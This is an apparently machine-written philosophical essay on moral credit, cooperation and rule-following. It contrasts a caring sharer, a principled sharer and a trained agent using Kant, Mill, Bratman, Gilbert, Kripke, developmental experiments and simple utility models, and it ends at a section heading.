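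Johnson King calls this the "Partial Credit Approach", because people don't have to be perfect to deserve praise. It suggests a more satisfying way to treat the hard cases, since we no longer have to decide which person has the one true moral motive. Huckleberry could get credit for caring about Jim, even if he gets none for trying to do right. Kant's grieving philanthropist could get credit for trying to do right, although he has stopped caring about the people he helps.

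On Cunningham's "Know How View", a person deserves credit when she does the right thing by using her knowledge of how to respond to moral reasons. He rejects the ideas that credit comes from responding to the reasons that make an act right or from a concern for rightness itself. His view would allow that someone could deserve credit if she is good at seeing what a situation requires but can't explain how she does it.

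### Can an act be right if the motive is bad?

Kant and Arpaly give the shopkeeper no credit, but neither denies that he charges the right price. John Stuart Mill makes the same distinction in a passage that Arpaly quotes. He writes that a person's motive makes no difference to whether her action is moral, but matters a great deal to "the worth of the agent". A man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward, though we may think better of him if he acts from duty.

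A critic asked Mill about a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea to torture him later. Mill answered that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in what he intends to do as well as in why he does it, because his rescue is the first step of a much worse act. Similarly, if the investor among the four sharers plans to demand ten dollars back for her five, she is making a loan on harsh terms, and we can judge it differently from a gift without mentioning her motive. If she only hopes that the stranger will be grateful, she does the same thing as the carer, and Mill would say that both of them act rightly.

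Van Zyl (2009), in *Accidental Rightness*, reports that most modern moral philosophers have agreed with Mill that an act can be right whatever its motive, but that some recent virtue ethicists, including Michael Slote and Rosalind Hursthouse, think motive affects whether an act is right. Herman has also argued against Mill's position. Course notes from Pomona College describe her example of an emergency doctor whose rule is to treat white patients first. One night the most badly injured patients all happen to be white, so he treats people in the same order a good doctor would. Herman thinks it is obvious that he still acts wrongly.

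Mill could reply that the doctor gave the patients the care they needed in the right order, and that we can condemn him and his rule without condemning that order. The rule will produce a wrong act if the next patient has a worse injury and is black. This reply seems to explain most of what is disturbing about the doctor. Neither side thinks he deserves credit for that night's work.

### Two agents who share equally

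A woman might give the stranger half of the ten dollars because she understands why equal shares are fair. She sees that neither of them has a better claim to the money, since neither did anything to earn it.

She deserves credit on Arpaly's and Markovits's views, because she is moved by what makes equal sharing right. Kant, Herman, Sliwa and Johnson King would also ask whether she cares about doing right. She probably does, since people who give up money because somebody else has an equal claim to it usually think they ought to. If she never had that thought, she would resemble Huckleberry, but without his false beliefs about morality. Johnson King might then give her credit for caring about fairness, but not for trying to act rightly.

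The trained agent deserves no credit on any of these views if it has only a habit of handing over five dollars. Arpaly says that if a purely atavistic mechanism had made Huckleberry help Jim, he would not have been acting for reasons at all, and the same is true of the habit. Sharing equally every time would not earn the agent credit either. Arpaly's invisible hand could make the shopkeeper perfectly reliable, and Herman accepts that motives other than duty can lead to right acts with any degree of regularity. Mill would add that the agent's gift can still be the right thing to do, and Aristotle similarly distinguished doing just acts from being a just person.

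If training has given the agent a representation of the rule "divide equally", the agent follows that rule. But it isn't trying to do the right thing, because it has no concern for rightness and may have no idea of it. On Cunningham's view, it would deserve moral credit only if it knew how to respond to the reasons for sharing, which is different from knowing how to divide a sum by two.

Arpaly's view is harder to apply if we also suppose that training left the agent with an ultimate desire for equal shares. Some people think that equality is good in itself. If they are right, the agent wants what makes its act right, and Arpaly and Markovits seem to have no reason to refuse it credit. But if equal shares are right only because the two players have equal claims, the agent is not acting for that reason. It wants equal shares whether or not the claims are equal, much as Ron spares Tamara for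 a reason unrelated to why he should.

The views differ most sharply about someone who falls between these two agents. Suppose the principled sharer learned from her parents that equal sharing is right and sincerely wants to do what is right, but has never understood why equal sharing is right. On Herman's reading of Kant, she deserves full credit because she gives up the five dollars to do her duty. Sliwa can agree if a person can come to know what is right by hearing it from trustworthy people. Arpaly would deny her credit unless she was also responding, perhaps without realising it, to the stranger's equal claim. Johnson King's later approach again seems the most reasonable. The sharer deserves some credit for trying to do right, and would deserve more if she also cared about what makes equal sharing right.

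The people who trained the agent may also deserve credit. If they taught it to divide equally because they saw that this was fair, they were responding to the right reasons, and the stranger got his five dollars as a result. It was no accident that the agent did the right thing, but it did so because of what its trainers cared about.

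## Does cooperation require any motive?

We usually require less to say that someone cooperated than to say that they deserve moral credit. Two removal workers who dislike each other and care only about their wages can still cooperate to get a piano down the stairs. But it isn't obvious what the minimum requirement for cooperation is. Some definitions don't require a mind, while others require people to intend to do something together, or to owe it to each other to do their parts.

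Suppose the trained agent and a partner carry a table across a yard for forty dollars. Its trainers taught it to lift one end of a load when somebody lifts the other, keep pace with that person, and divide any pay equally. They deliver the table, and the agent hands its partner twenty dollars. The next day they carry another table, and halfway across the yard the partner stumbles and loses his grip. He could carry on if the agent put down its end and helped him lift his again. Nobody taught the agent what to do when a partner stumbles, so it stands still holding up its end, though it will still give him half of whatever they earn.

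### Cooperation without a mind

In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) define cooperation in evolutionary biology as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes by-products. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants would produce it even if there were no beetles. Similarly, two species of bacteria might each live on the other's waste without cooperating. They would begin to cooperate if one species evolved to produce more waste because this helped the other, which then produced more food for the first.

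Biological altruism requires the actor to have fewer offspring over its lifetime as a result, but cooperation doesn't. A biologist who sees a bird feeding another bird's chicks may not know whether the helper ends up with fewer offspring or benefits from living in a larger group. The feeding counts as cooperation in either case, as long as natural selection favoured it partly because it helps the chicks or their parents. West and colleagues admit that it can be hard to establish whether natural selection favoured a behaviour for this reason when both sides benefit.

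The definition concerns natural selection, so it doesn't apply directly to habits that trainers have instilled. We could extend it by substituting the trainers' choices for natural selection. If they kept the habit of equal division because it benefited the agent's partners, the agent cooperates when it hands over the twenty dollars. If they chose equal division only because it made the accounts easy to check, the partner is more like the dung beetle. Standing still helps nobody, but the stumble doesn't change whether the lifting and the sharing count as cooperation, because it doesn't change the trainers' reasons for instilling them.

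### Cooperation as a move in a game

The move that game theorists call "cooperate" can have very different payoffs from one game to another. In an example from West and colleagues, two individuals can each spend 2 units of fitness to produce 6, which the pair divides equally. If both spend, each gains a net 4. If only one does, the one who spends gains a net 1 and the other gains 3. If neither does, neither gains anything.

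The individual who spends is the "cooperator", but she does not need to care about the other. She gets 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects, so even a completely selfish individual would cooperate here, though she would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Some biologists call this cooperation "weakly altruistic" because a lone cooperator gets less than the defector beside her. West and colleagues object that she still gets more than she would have by defecting.

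Animals can also make the cooperative move without agreeing to do so. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes an experiment by Duguid and colleagues based on the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player can take a small, safe reward or try for a larger one that two players must work together to get. Pairs of chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared a few metres away, and any chimpanzee that went for the bananas lost its raisins. In almost every trial, one chimpanzee set off and the other followed. They did worse when a barrier made it hard to see each other, yet they never called or gestured before leaving their raisins, whereas human children often did.

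Game theory doesn't specify which moves count as cooperation, so the theorist has to choose. She could describe the table job as a game with two moves, "lift" and "slack", and call lifting cooperation. The trained agent lifted, so it cooperated. But if she decides that the game continues after the stumble, adds a second stage with the moves "help" and "stand still", and calls helping cooperation, then the agent defected by standing still.

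### Bratman's shared cooperative activity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives walking together, painting a house together and a football team's pass play as examples of what philosophers want to explain. Few philosophers doubt that people do such things together, but they disagree about what "together" means. The philosopher Michael Bratman compares walking with a friend and walking beside a stranger. You may match the stranger's pace and take care not to bump into him without the two of you walking together.

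In a 1992 article, Bratman proposed that a shared cooperative activity has three features:

1. Mutual responsiveness: each participant tries to fit what she does to what the other intends and does, and knows that the other is trying to do the same.
2. Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do it together.
3. Commitment to mutual support: each is prepared to help the other do his part.

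None of these features requires goodwill. Bratman allows participants to have different reasons for their commitment, so two people can cooperate in carrying a table even if one wants the money and the other wants the table out of his house.

Bratman illustrates the third feature with two singers who each intend to sing a duet and carefully fit their notes to each other's. But each would be delighted to see the other embarrassed, and would not help if the other lost his place. They intentionally sing the duet together, but Bratman denies that this is a shared *cooperative* activity. Even if neither makes a mistake, it isn't one, because cooperation depends on whether they are prepared to help. He requires only that each would help in at least some of the situations where the other needed it.

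*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out Bratman's later account, in which a central element is each person's intention that they act together by way of both people's intentions. Each person's intention also depends on the other's continuing, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Someone with such an intention would usually help. If I intend that *we* get the table across the yard, and we can't unless you recover your grip, then helping you is a means to what I intend, even if I don't like you at all. The investor, who wants to be paid, would help for this reason. But her intention gives her no reason to find ice for your ankle once the table has arrived, while someone who cared about you would want to do that too.

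The trained agent keeps pace with its partner, so it is responsive to him at least in the way that we are to strangers on a pavement. If it has only a habit of lifting when someone else lifts, it doesn't intend that the two of them do anything, and it was not cooperating in Bratman's sense even on the first day. If training instead gave it the goal of getting the table across the yard with its partner, it is odd that it stands still after the stumble. Perhaps it doesn't realise that helping would achieve the goal, or perhaps its goal was never more than to hold up its own end. In the second case, the stumble showed that the agent had never been cooperating.

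### Gilbert's joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks the difference between the friend and the stranger lies in what people owe each other. You have no complaint if the stranger suddenly walks faster, but you are entitled to call your friend back if she does so without a word. According to Gilbert, you and your friend made a joint commitment when you each openly expressed readiness to walk together. Neither of you can cancel it alone, so a friend who no longer feels like walking is still bound until you release her.

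The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, drawing on Gilbert, explains that people who make a joint commitment are entitled to rebuke each other for playing their parts badly or dividing the gains unfairly. Bratman (2008) stresses that Gilbert does not regard these entitlements and obligations as essentially moral. On her view, a burglar who drops his end of a stolen table has let his accomplice down, even though the burglary is wrong. Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks they can act together without any. For example, two friends might agree to walk together on the understanding that either may leave whenever she likes.

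On Gilbert's account, if the trained agent really has joined in a commitment to move the table, it remains bound after the stumble, however little it wants to help. It owes its partner more than half the pay, and he may justifiably complain that it is just standing there. Bratman holds that an agent that would never help isn't engaged in a shared cooperative activity, whereas on Gilbert's account it can be party to a joint commitment and be failing to keep it.

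It is less clear that the agent could make such a commitment. *The Sense of Commitment* points out that a commitment in the strict philosophical sense requires one person to express willingness, another to acknowledge it, and both to know that this has happened. An agent that lifts whenever somebody else lifts has not expressed willingness to do anything. The paper raises the same difficulty about very young children. An eighteen-month-old can pull one end of a tube while someone else pulls the other, to get the stickers inside. Each relies on the other, but the child may not understand common knowledge. The paper therefore suggests that young children may respond to commitments in some less demanding sense. The trained agent's partner also relies on it, and might feel let down even if it never made him a commitment in the strict sense.

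### Team reasoning

Economists and philosophers have also tried to explain cooperation by how people reason. Suppose the yard has a wide gate and a narrow one, and the carriers can't talk. If both head for the wide gate, the job takes ten minutes. If both head for the narrow gate, it takes twenty, and if they pull in different directions, the table doesn't move. The wide gate is obviously the better choice, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why using standard game theory. Under that theory, each carrier should head for whichever gate she expects the other to choose, so if each expects the other to choose the narrow gate, they both act rationally by choosing it.

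More concern for each other would not solve the problem. A carrier who cared as much about her partner's time as her own would be even keener to choose the same gate as him, but she still wouldn't know which one he would choose.

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed the idea that people can solve such problems by team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what he will probably do?" She works out that the pair will do best if both go to the wide gate, and does her part by going there. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would likewise conclude that both players should cooperate.

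Bacharach thought that whether people use team reasoning depends on whether they see the situation as a problem for "us". Sugden added that a team reasoner need not do her part unless she has reason to expect the others to do theirs. Gold and Sugden argued that people could meet Bratman's conditions while each only responding sensibly to what they expect the others to do, and that intentions are properly collective when they come from team reasoning.

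A team reasoner whose partner stumbles will help him if the best plan for the pair is to finish the job. She has to think of the two of them as a unit with a goal, but she doesn't have to feel sorry for him. The trained agent doesn't think of itself and its partner as a unit. Its rule covers only how the money is divided, and the shares would be equal even if they delivered the table late or never delivered it.

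### Children who have already had their reward

The stumble helps separate doing one's own part from being committed to the whole task. *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals* (Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello, 2012) tested this difference with 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, who worked in pairs on an apparatus. One child in each pair got her reward early. Her partner could get his only if she kept working, though she had nothing more to gain.

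The older children eagerly helped their unlucky partners, but the younger ones did not. A second study confirmed that the younger children understood the task, so they did not fail to help merely because they were confused. The older children helped less readily in a control condition in which they had not been collaborating. This suggests that they had a motive beyond ordinary sympathy, because sympathy alone should have led them to help about as readily in both conditions.

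The older children behaved as Bratman's third feature requires, but their reasons are less clear. They might have wanted to finish what they had started together, or felt they owed it to the other child. They might also have learned a rule against walking away from a shared game. A child who follows such a rule will keep pulling just as a child with a joint goal does.

*Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013) describes a study closer to the case of the table. Three-year-olds who had agreed to do a puzzle with a puppet were more likely to wait for it, help it and take over its role than children who worked on a separate puzzle, but they were not clearly more likely to divide the rewards equally. The trained agent, by contrast, always divides the rewards equally but doesn't help.

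### Equal shares after working together

Other experiments have found that working together does affect how children share. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, ran three studies with children and three with chimpanzees. In the first, 48 children aged two or three worked in pairs. Each pair had to pull both ends of a rope at once to bring a board within reach. The board started with two marbles at each end, but one rolled across as the board moved, leaving one child with three marbles and the other with one. In the comparison condition, the board was already within reach and the marbles were already divided three to one. At both ages, the child with three marbles gave one up more often when the pair had pulled the board together.

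This result had at least two other possible explanations. The unlucky child seemed to lose a marble that had started at her end, so the lucky child might only have been returning it. The children had also worked in one condition but not the other. The second study, with 144 children, therefore began with all four marbles in a bunch and added a condition in which each child pulled a separate rope. Three-year-olds shared more often after pulling together than after pulling separately or doing no work. Two-year-olds now made no distinction between the conditions.

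The third study tested whether the children were behaving like the investor. A lucky child might give up a marble because she feared that her partner would refuse to pull next time. To rule this out, the researchers showed three-year-olds that only one set of marbles was left, and tested only those who said this would be the last game. Pairs who had worked together ended up with equal shares 75% of the time, compared with 25% for pairs who had worked separately. With 24 pairs in all, that works out to nine of twelve pairs against three of twelve, a large difference between small groups. But the children in each pair came from the same kindergarten, so a lucky child might still have wanted to stay on good terms with someone she would see again.

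The researchers tested 12 chimpanzees with a similar board, except that one piece of food fell onto a see-saw. In the first version, the lucky chimpanzee never actively tipped the food to its partner, and in 63% of trials the partner quickly took the food. In the second version, the partner could not work the see-saw, and the lucky chimpanzee took the food 98% of the time. In the third, the lucky chimpanzee could not get the food at all, and it tipped the food to its partner in 17% of trials. Whether the two had worked together made no significant difference in any version.

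The third version is the best evidence that collaboration did not affect whether the chimpanzees shared, because they shared so rarely in the other two that an effect would have been hard to detect. Melis, Schneider and Tomasello (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, share food in the same way*, from two further experiments with captive pairs.

The comparison between species was imperfect because the children divided marbles while the chimpanzees divided food. In National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*, the researchers replied that children in another experiment had shared both food and other items, and that children love the marbles and were eager to keep them when they had not collaborated. According to Science News' *Kids share, chimps stash*, Hamann also insisted that the chimpanzees had thoroughly understood the device.

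Hamann and colleagues suggest that children's first idea of fair distribution may be that people who work together should share the results equally. They think this tendency could have evolved because our ancestors avoided partners who took more than their share. If so, equal sharing is cooperation in the biologists' sense, because natural selection favoured it partly for what it gave the partner. The anthropologist Kim Hill called the finding about children very important, but told Science News that sharing among modern foragers often means exchanging different goods and services, such as berries for firewood, rather than dividing the product of one task.

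The three-year-olds' sharing depended on whether they had worked with the other child, so it does not fit a simple rule of equal division. A child who followed that rule would share windfalls equally too, as the trained agent would. Their sharing could instead come from a narrower rule, that people who work together get the same, or from a feeling for someone who has just helped them.

### Why cooperation is easier to ascribe

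Whether the carer is a psychological altruist depends on what she ultimately wants. Two people carrying a table together are cooperating whether they do it for money, out of friendship or because they promised to. The investor's hope of a return disqualifies her as a psychological altruist, but people can cooperate while hoping for a return, and most who cooperate at work expect to be paid. Behaviour is also better evidence of cooperation than of altruism. We can see whether people wait for each other, adjust to each other and help when something goes wrong, but people with quite different ultimate desires can do all of these things.

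But perhaps this argument succeeds only because it has moved the motive elsewhere. A motorised trolley could hold up one end of the table and keep pace with the man at the other end, and an attached machine could pay him half the money. He would be using the trolley, not cooperating with it. If we deny that the trolley cooperates because it has no commitment to the task, we should say the same of a trained agent that has only habits. This matters in practice to the partner, who needs to know what will happen if he trips.

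This is a serious objection to the idea that cooperation in the full sense requires no state of mind. The definitions from biology and game theory avoid it only by leaving out something most of us expect from a partner. Yet Bratman's conditions may be too strict when many people are involved. A conscript may not care whether his army wins, and a bored factory worker may not care whether the cars get built, but it would be strange to say that neither cooperates with anyone.

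The objection also doesn't show that cooperation requires altruism. The trolley lacks a commitment to getting the table across the yard with its partner, but an agent could have that commitment for its wages or because of a rule. The trained agent's teachers might try to instil this commitment by adding the rule "help a partner who stumbles". That rule would get the second table across the yard, but it would not be enough if the partner fainted or found the gate locked, unless the agent had also acquired the goal that the two of them finish the job.

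## What would a rule-follower and an altruist do in a new situation?

The trained agent may never have met anything like a partner who faints or a gate that turns out to be locked. To predict what it will do, we need to know what it learned from earlier situations, which we can't work out from its good behaviour alone.

### Many rules fit the same record

Suppose the trained agent has divided ten dollars with one other person a hundred times and handed over five dollars every time. The money always lay on a table, neither person had any other money, and the trainers rewarded even splits. At least four rules fit this record, but they lead to different actions in new situations.

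| Rule | Two other people, $12 on the table | One other person, who already has $4, and $10 on the table | The trainer starts rewarding agents who keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal amount | Gives $4 to each | Gives $5 | Still gives half |
| Everyone ends up with an equal total | Gives $4 to each | Gives $3, so that both have $7 | Still gives half |
| Hand over half of what is on the table | Gives away $6 | Gives $5 | Still gives half |
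| Do whatever the trainer rewards | Depends on the trainer | Depends on the trainer | Gives nothing |

The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical conclusion from problems of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his main example. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the right answer, given what you have always meant by "plus", is 5. Perhaps you have always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quus. The choice of 57 is only for convenience, since, as Jackman observes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, there must be some number that you have never reached.

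The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers and that you remember everything you have done. He asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus and not quus. You might say that you follow a procedure, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. He will reply that perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which differs from counting only in cases you have never met.

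The same problem arises with sharing. If we found the instruction "divide equally" inside the trained agent, we would still need to know whether "equally" referred to amounts or outcomes. A further instruction explaining the word would also need interpreting.

The trainers want to know what the agent will do with a thousand dollars, while the sceptic asks what would make one division the correct way to continue. If the agent kept the whole thousand, the trainers would have their answer, but the sceptic would still ask whether it had broken the rule "divide equally" or followed another rule with an exception for large sums.

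### What could settle which rule it is?

The reply that philosophers have discussed most is an appeal to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, which rule the agent follows might depend on what it would do with a thousand dollars, even if nobody ever offers it that much.

Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime, so a person's dispositions also fit a function that departs from addition only for those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes an exchange about this between Simon Blackburn and Paul Boghossian. Blackburn pointed out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there, so perhaps people also have dispositions they will never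 get the chance to show. Boghossian answered that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. The difficulty hardly affects sharing, since the agent could respond to any sum of money anyone is likely to offer it.

Mistakes are also a problem for the view that a person's dispositions determine what she means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and got it wrong, but on this view she means some other function, and 28 is correct. By the same reasoning, a man who would keep a thousand dollars rather than divide it has never accepted the rule "divide equally", so he can't break it by giving in to temptation.

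Jared Warren has proposed that we count only what a person would reliably do in normal conditions, such as when she isn't drunk or exhausted. The encyclopedia questions whether anyone can specify the right conditions without already assuming what the person means. The same difficulty arises with a thousand dollars, which might be an abnormal temptation that interferes with the man's rule or a normal case that shows his rule has an exception, since his dispositions are the same either way.

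Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, stops looking for a fact about the individual that settles which rule she is following. He holds that we can justifiably say someone means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases, and that other people can correct her when they don't. On this view, an agent that kept the thousand dollars divided it wrongly if the people around it would say so. But Blackburn objected that a community's responses are also finite, and fit just as many strange rules as one person's. People who have only shared among the well fed may also disagree about how much to give a starving man. Where they agree, their judgment settles what the agent ought to do, but the agent may do something else.

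Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, and see a further difference between people and trained machines. Other people keep correcting a speaker for as long as she talks to them, whereas a model taking a test is checked only against a fixed set of past judgements.

Another reply is that we should prefer simpler rules. David Lewis thought that adding large numbers counts as going on in the same way as before, while "quadding" them is doing something different. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an extra clause for large numbers. This suggests that the agent will divide the thousand dollars evenly, since "give half" needs no extra clause about large sums.

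Kripke and Crispin Wright objected that you normally just know what you mean, without looking for the simplest explanation of your past behaviour. This is a good objection to using simplicity to explain how we know what we mean, but it gives an observer no reason to ignore simplicity when she predicts what somebody else will do. She will have difficulty choosing between "equal amounts", "equal totals" and "half of what is on the table", though, because they all seem about equally simple. A learner may also find some rules easier to acquire for reasons unrelated to how simple they seem to us.

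A learner can match the simplest rule in every case its trainers have tried without having learned that rule. Barman and colleagues found this with addition. Models trained on numbers up to a certain length added numbers of that length almost perfectly, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, even though the rule for adding is the same at any length. Barman and colleagues also examined six ways of steering models towards the general rule. Many helped with longer numbers, some considerably, but none eliminated the collapse. These results don't show that every learner fails just beyond its training, and other researchers have found that success with longer numbers depends strongly on how the training presents them.

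### Three agents and a pizza

We can also assume we know how an agent makes decisions and work out what it would do. Take Kitcher's pizza again, and suppose an agent has it and another person is in the room. To a hungry person, the whole pizza is worth 10, three quarters 9, half 7, a quarter 1 and nothing 0.

The carer gives equal weight to both people's wants, so her θ is 0.5 and she scores a division by averaging what the two shares are worth. The principled sharer, in this simplified version, gives no weight to the other person's wants. She scores a division by what her own share is worth to her, but subtracts 4 if the two amounts are unequal and she thinks her rule applies. The trained agent repeats the response it learned for the most similar case in its training, without scoring anything. Its training consisted of handing over half a pizza to hungry people.

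If the other person is hungry, all three share evenly. The carer scores an even split at 7 and every other division at 5. The principled sharer scores an even split at 7 and keeping the whole pizza at 6, because she takes 4 off its value of 10. (She would share evenly as long as she took off more than 3.)

Now suppose the other person has just eaten, so pizza is worth nothing to him. The carer scores keeping it all at 5 and sharing evenly at 3.5, so she keeps it. The principled sharer's scores haven't changed, so she gives him half even though he doesn't want it. If her principle were instead that people who both want something should get equal shares, it wouldn't apply here, and she would keep the pizza. We therefore can't predict what she will do just from knowing that she believes in equality.

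The next person is starving. Nothing is worth 0 to him, a quarter of the pizza is worth 2, half is worth 6, and three quarters or more is worth 18, because he needs that much to recover. The carer's scores are:

| Share she gives him | Worth to her | Worth to him | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| A quarter | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Half | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 18 | 9.5 |
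| All | 0 | 18 | 9 |

The altruist gives him three quarters of the food. She would do the same even if she cared somewhat more about herself than about him, as long as her θ was below two thirds. The principled sharer gives him half, because his need for the food doesn't affect her scores.

In the fourth case the other person is hungry in the ordinary way, but the principled sharer has no cue that her rule applies. Perhaps she learned to share at the family table, and she is now eating pizza on a park bench when a hungry stranger sits down beside her. It doesn't occur to her that there is anything to divide, so she subtracts nothing for inequality. Keeping the pizza scores 10 and sharing it evenly scores 7, so she keeps it. The carer notices that the stranger is hungry, and shares.

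Finally, suppose that both people have gone without food all day, so every share is worth twice as much to each of them as in the original case. The carer scores an even split at 14 and keeping everything at 10, so she still shares. The principled sharer also scores an even split at 14, but she now scores keeping everything at 20 − 4 = 16, so she keeps everything. She would do so whenever the values rose by more than a third. This assumes that she always takes off 4, however much is at stake. If she minded an unequal split twice as much when the food was worth twice as much, she would take off 8 and share. If she treated the rule as absolute, she would share however much the pizza was worth to her.

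| Case | The carer | The principled sharer | The trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other person is hungry | Gives half | Gives half | Gives half, as in training |
| The other person isn't hungry | Keeps it all | Gives half | Probably gives half, if it never met anyone who had already eaten |
| The other person is starving | Gives three quarters | Gives half | Probably gives half, if it never met anyone who was starving |
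| Nothing signals that the rule applies | Gives half | Keeps it all | Unknown without its training cues |
| All values double | Gives half | Keeps it all | Gives half if it registers no change; otherwise unknown |

To predict what the trained agent will do, we need to know which cases its training included and which differences between cases affect its behaviour. If it shares whenever there is a person and a pizza, it will hand over half to anyone, hungry or not. If it shares only when there is also a table, it will hand over nothing on a park bench. Suppose the trainers always used pizzas with eight slices. The agent might have learned to hand over half the pizza or to hand over four slices, and its past behaviour fits both rules. Given a pizza with sixteen slices, it will hand over eight under the first rule and four under the second.

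The trained agent may well act exactly like the principled sharer whether the other person is hungry, not hungry or starving, so an observer who saw only those cases couldn't tell a habit of sharing from a sincere belief in equal shares. When the values double, the sincere believer may keep the pizza while the agent with the habit goes on sharing, so sharing when the stakes are high isn't always a sign of a better motive.

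### When a rule is the more reliable guide

The carer does better than the principled sharer in several of these cases, but we have assumed that she cares as much about the other person as about herself. Few people care that much about everyone. If she disliked the hungry man, her θ might be 0.8, and she would keep the pizza, as would anyone with a θ above 0.7. The principled sharer's scores don't depend on whether the sharer likes him.

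Sympathy can also run out. The carer might share with the first hungry person she meets, but by the fifth her θ has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, and she keeps the pizza. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. L. Mackie believed that all moral judgements are false, but that accepting some of them helps people to cooperate where "the limitation of men's sympathies" would otherwise prevent it.

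The carer also has to know what other people want. If a hungry man is too proud to say so and she believes he has eaten, she will keep the whole pizza, however much she cares about him. The principled sharer only needs to notice that he is there and split the pizza in half. A rule of equal shares is therefore a better guide than sympathy when wants are hard to judge and most people are about equally hungry, but a worse one when needs differ widely and are easy to see.

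Rules can weaken too. If the principled sharer gets used to unequal splits and subtracts only 2 for an unequal one, she will keep the pizza even in the original case.

Most people probably have some sympathy and some attachment to rules. Suppose somebody averages both people's values, as the carer does, and also subtracts 4 for an unequal split when her rule applies. If she is so tired that her θ rises to 0.9, she still shares because of her rule, just as dread of punishment could make people share in Kitcher's early bands. On the park bench, where she doesn't think of the rule, she shares out of sympathy alone. She also shares when all the values double.

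But the rule makes her less helpful to the starving man. Giving him three quarters now scores 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, and giving him half scores 6.5, so she gives him half. She would give him the three quarters he needs only if she subtracted less than 3 for an unequal split, or if her rule had an exception for emergencies.

### Working backwards from choices to motives

We were told what each agent wants and worked out what it will do, but an observer usually has to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour.

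Traditional economic theory avoids the problem because it uses "utility" only to summarise consistent choices. Clavien quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who says that consistent people necessarily behave "as though maximizing the expected value of something", whether they intend to or not. This description could fit both the trained agent and the carer.

The problem comes from treating the "something" as the agent's own interest. In *Rational fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticises what he calls "definitional egoism", which requires only that a person's choices be consistent. By this definition, the carer is an egoist whether she consistently shares or consistently keeps everything. Economists often use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she ought to do and her actual choices. Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do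 all these things?" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). It can't do them all for the principled sharer. When she gives half her pizza to a man who isn't hungry, she chooses what she thinks is right, but it is worse for her and no better for him.

Economists who do try to describe motives, by adding preferences for fairness or revenge, face a different problem. Clavien points out that they can in principle add any number of such preferences. With enough of them, an economist can explain any record of choices.

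Suppose a woman shares evenly with a hungry man but gives a starving man only half. This looks like evidence that she follows a rule, since the carer gave him three quarters. But there are other ways to represent altruism. Clavien describes a model by Akçay and colleagues (2009) that multiplies the two people's payoffs instead of adding them:

u = w₁ × w₂^β

Here w₁ is the agent's payoff, w₂ is her partner's, and β is how much she cares about her partner's. If β is 1 and we use the pizza values as payoffs, an even split with the hungry man scores 7 × 7 = 49, and no other division scores more than 9. With the starving man, giving half scores 7 × 6 = 42 and giving three quarters scores only 1 × 18 = 18. An agent who chose by this formula would give half in both cases, as the principled sharer does, though the formula doesn't mention a rule. (If the other person isn't hungry, every division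 scores 0, so the formula doesn't favour any of them.)

An observer who thinks the woman is principled can adjust his account just as easily. If she keeps the pizza when the other person isn't hungry, he can say that her rule covers only people who want food. If she shares when all the values double, he can say that she takes off 7 for an unequal split rather than 4, so that keeping the pizza scores 13 and sharing it scores 14. Either change might be correct, but if he can change his account after every choice, he can never be wrong. He could even give her a separate preference for each choice she has made, which would fit her past choices perfectly but wouldn't help him predict the next one. Clavien notes that many economists avoid utility functions with many variables because such functions predict poorly.

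To test the accounts, the observer therefore has to predict the woman's choice before he sees it. He first needs to find out what the shares are worth to each person without relying on the choice he wants to explain. He might do this by seeing how much each of them would pay for a slice when nobody else was affected. He can then use some of the woman's choices to estimate her θ and how much she takes off for an unequal split, and use these estimates to write down a prediction for a case he hasn't yet observed. The rival accounts must lead to different predictions in that case. The original pizza can't distinguish them, since all three agents share it evenly.

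Even a successful prediction is evidence only against accounts that imply different behaviour. The principled sharer might take 4 off for an unequal split because she wants to be fair or because she expects to feel guilty, and either motive would lead her to act the same way in all five cases. To tell which motive she has, we would need something like the imaginary pill that let her feel just as good about not sharing.

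## What do experiments show about why people share?

In a dictator game, experimenters can test why people share by changing the dictator's options but not the other player's wants. A dictator who gives because she cares about those wants, or because she thinks giving is right, should keep giving, since the change affects neither reason. If many people stop, they probably had some other reason for giving.

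### When the dictator may also take

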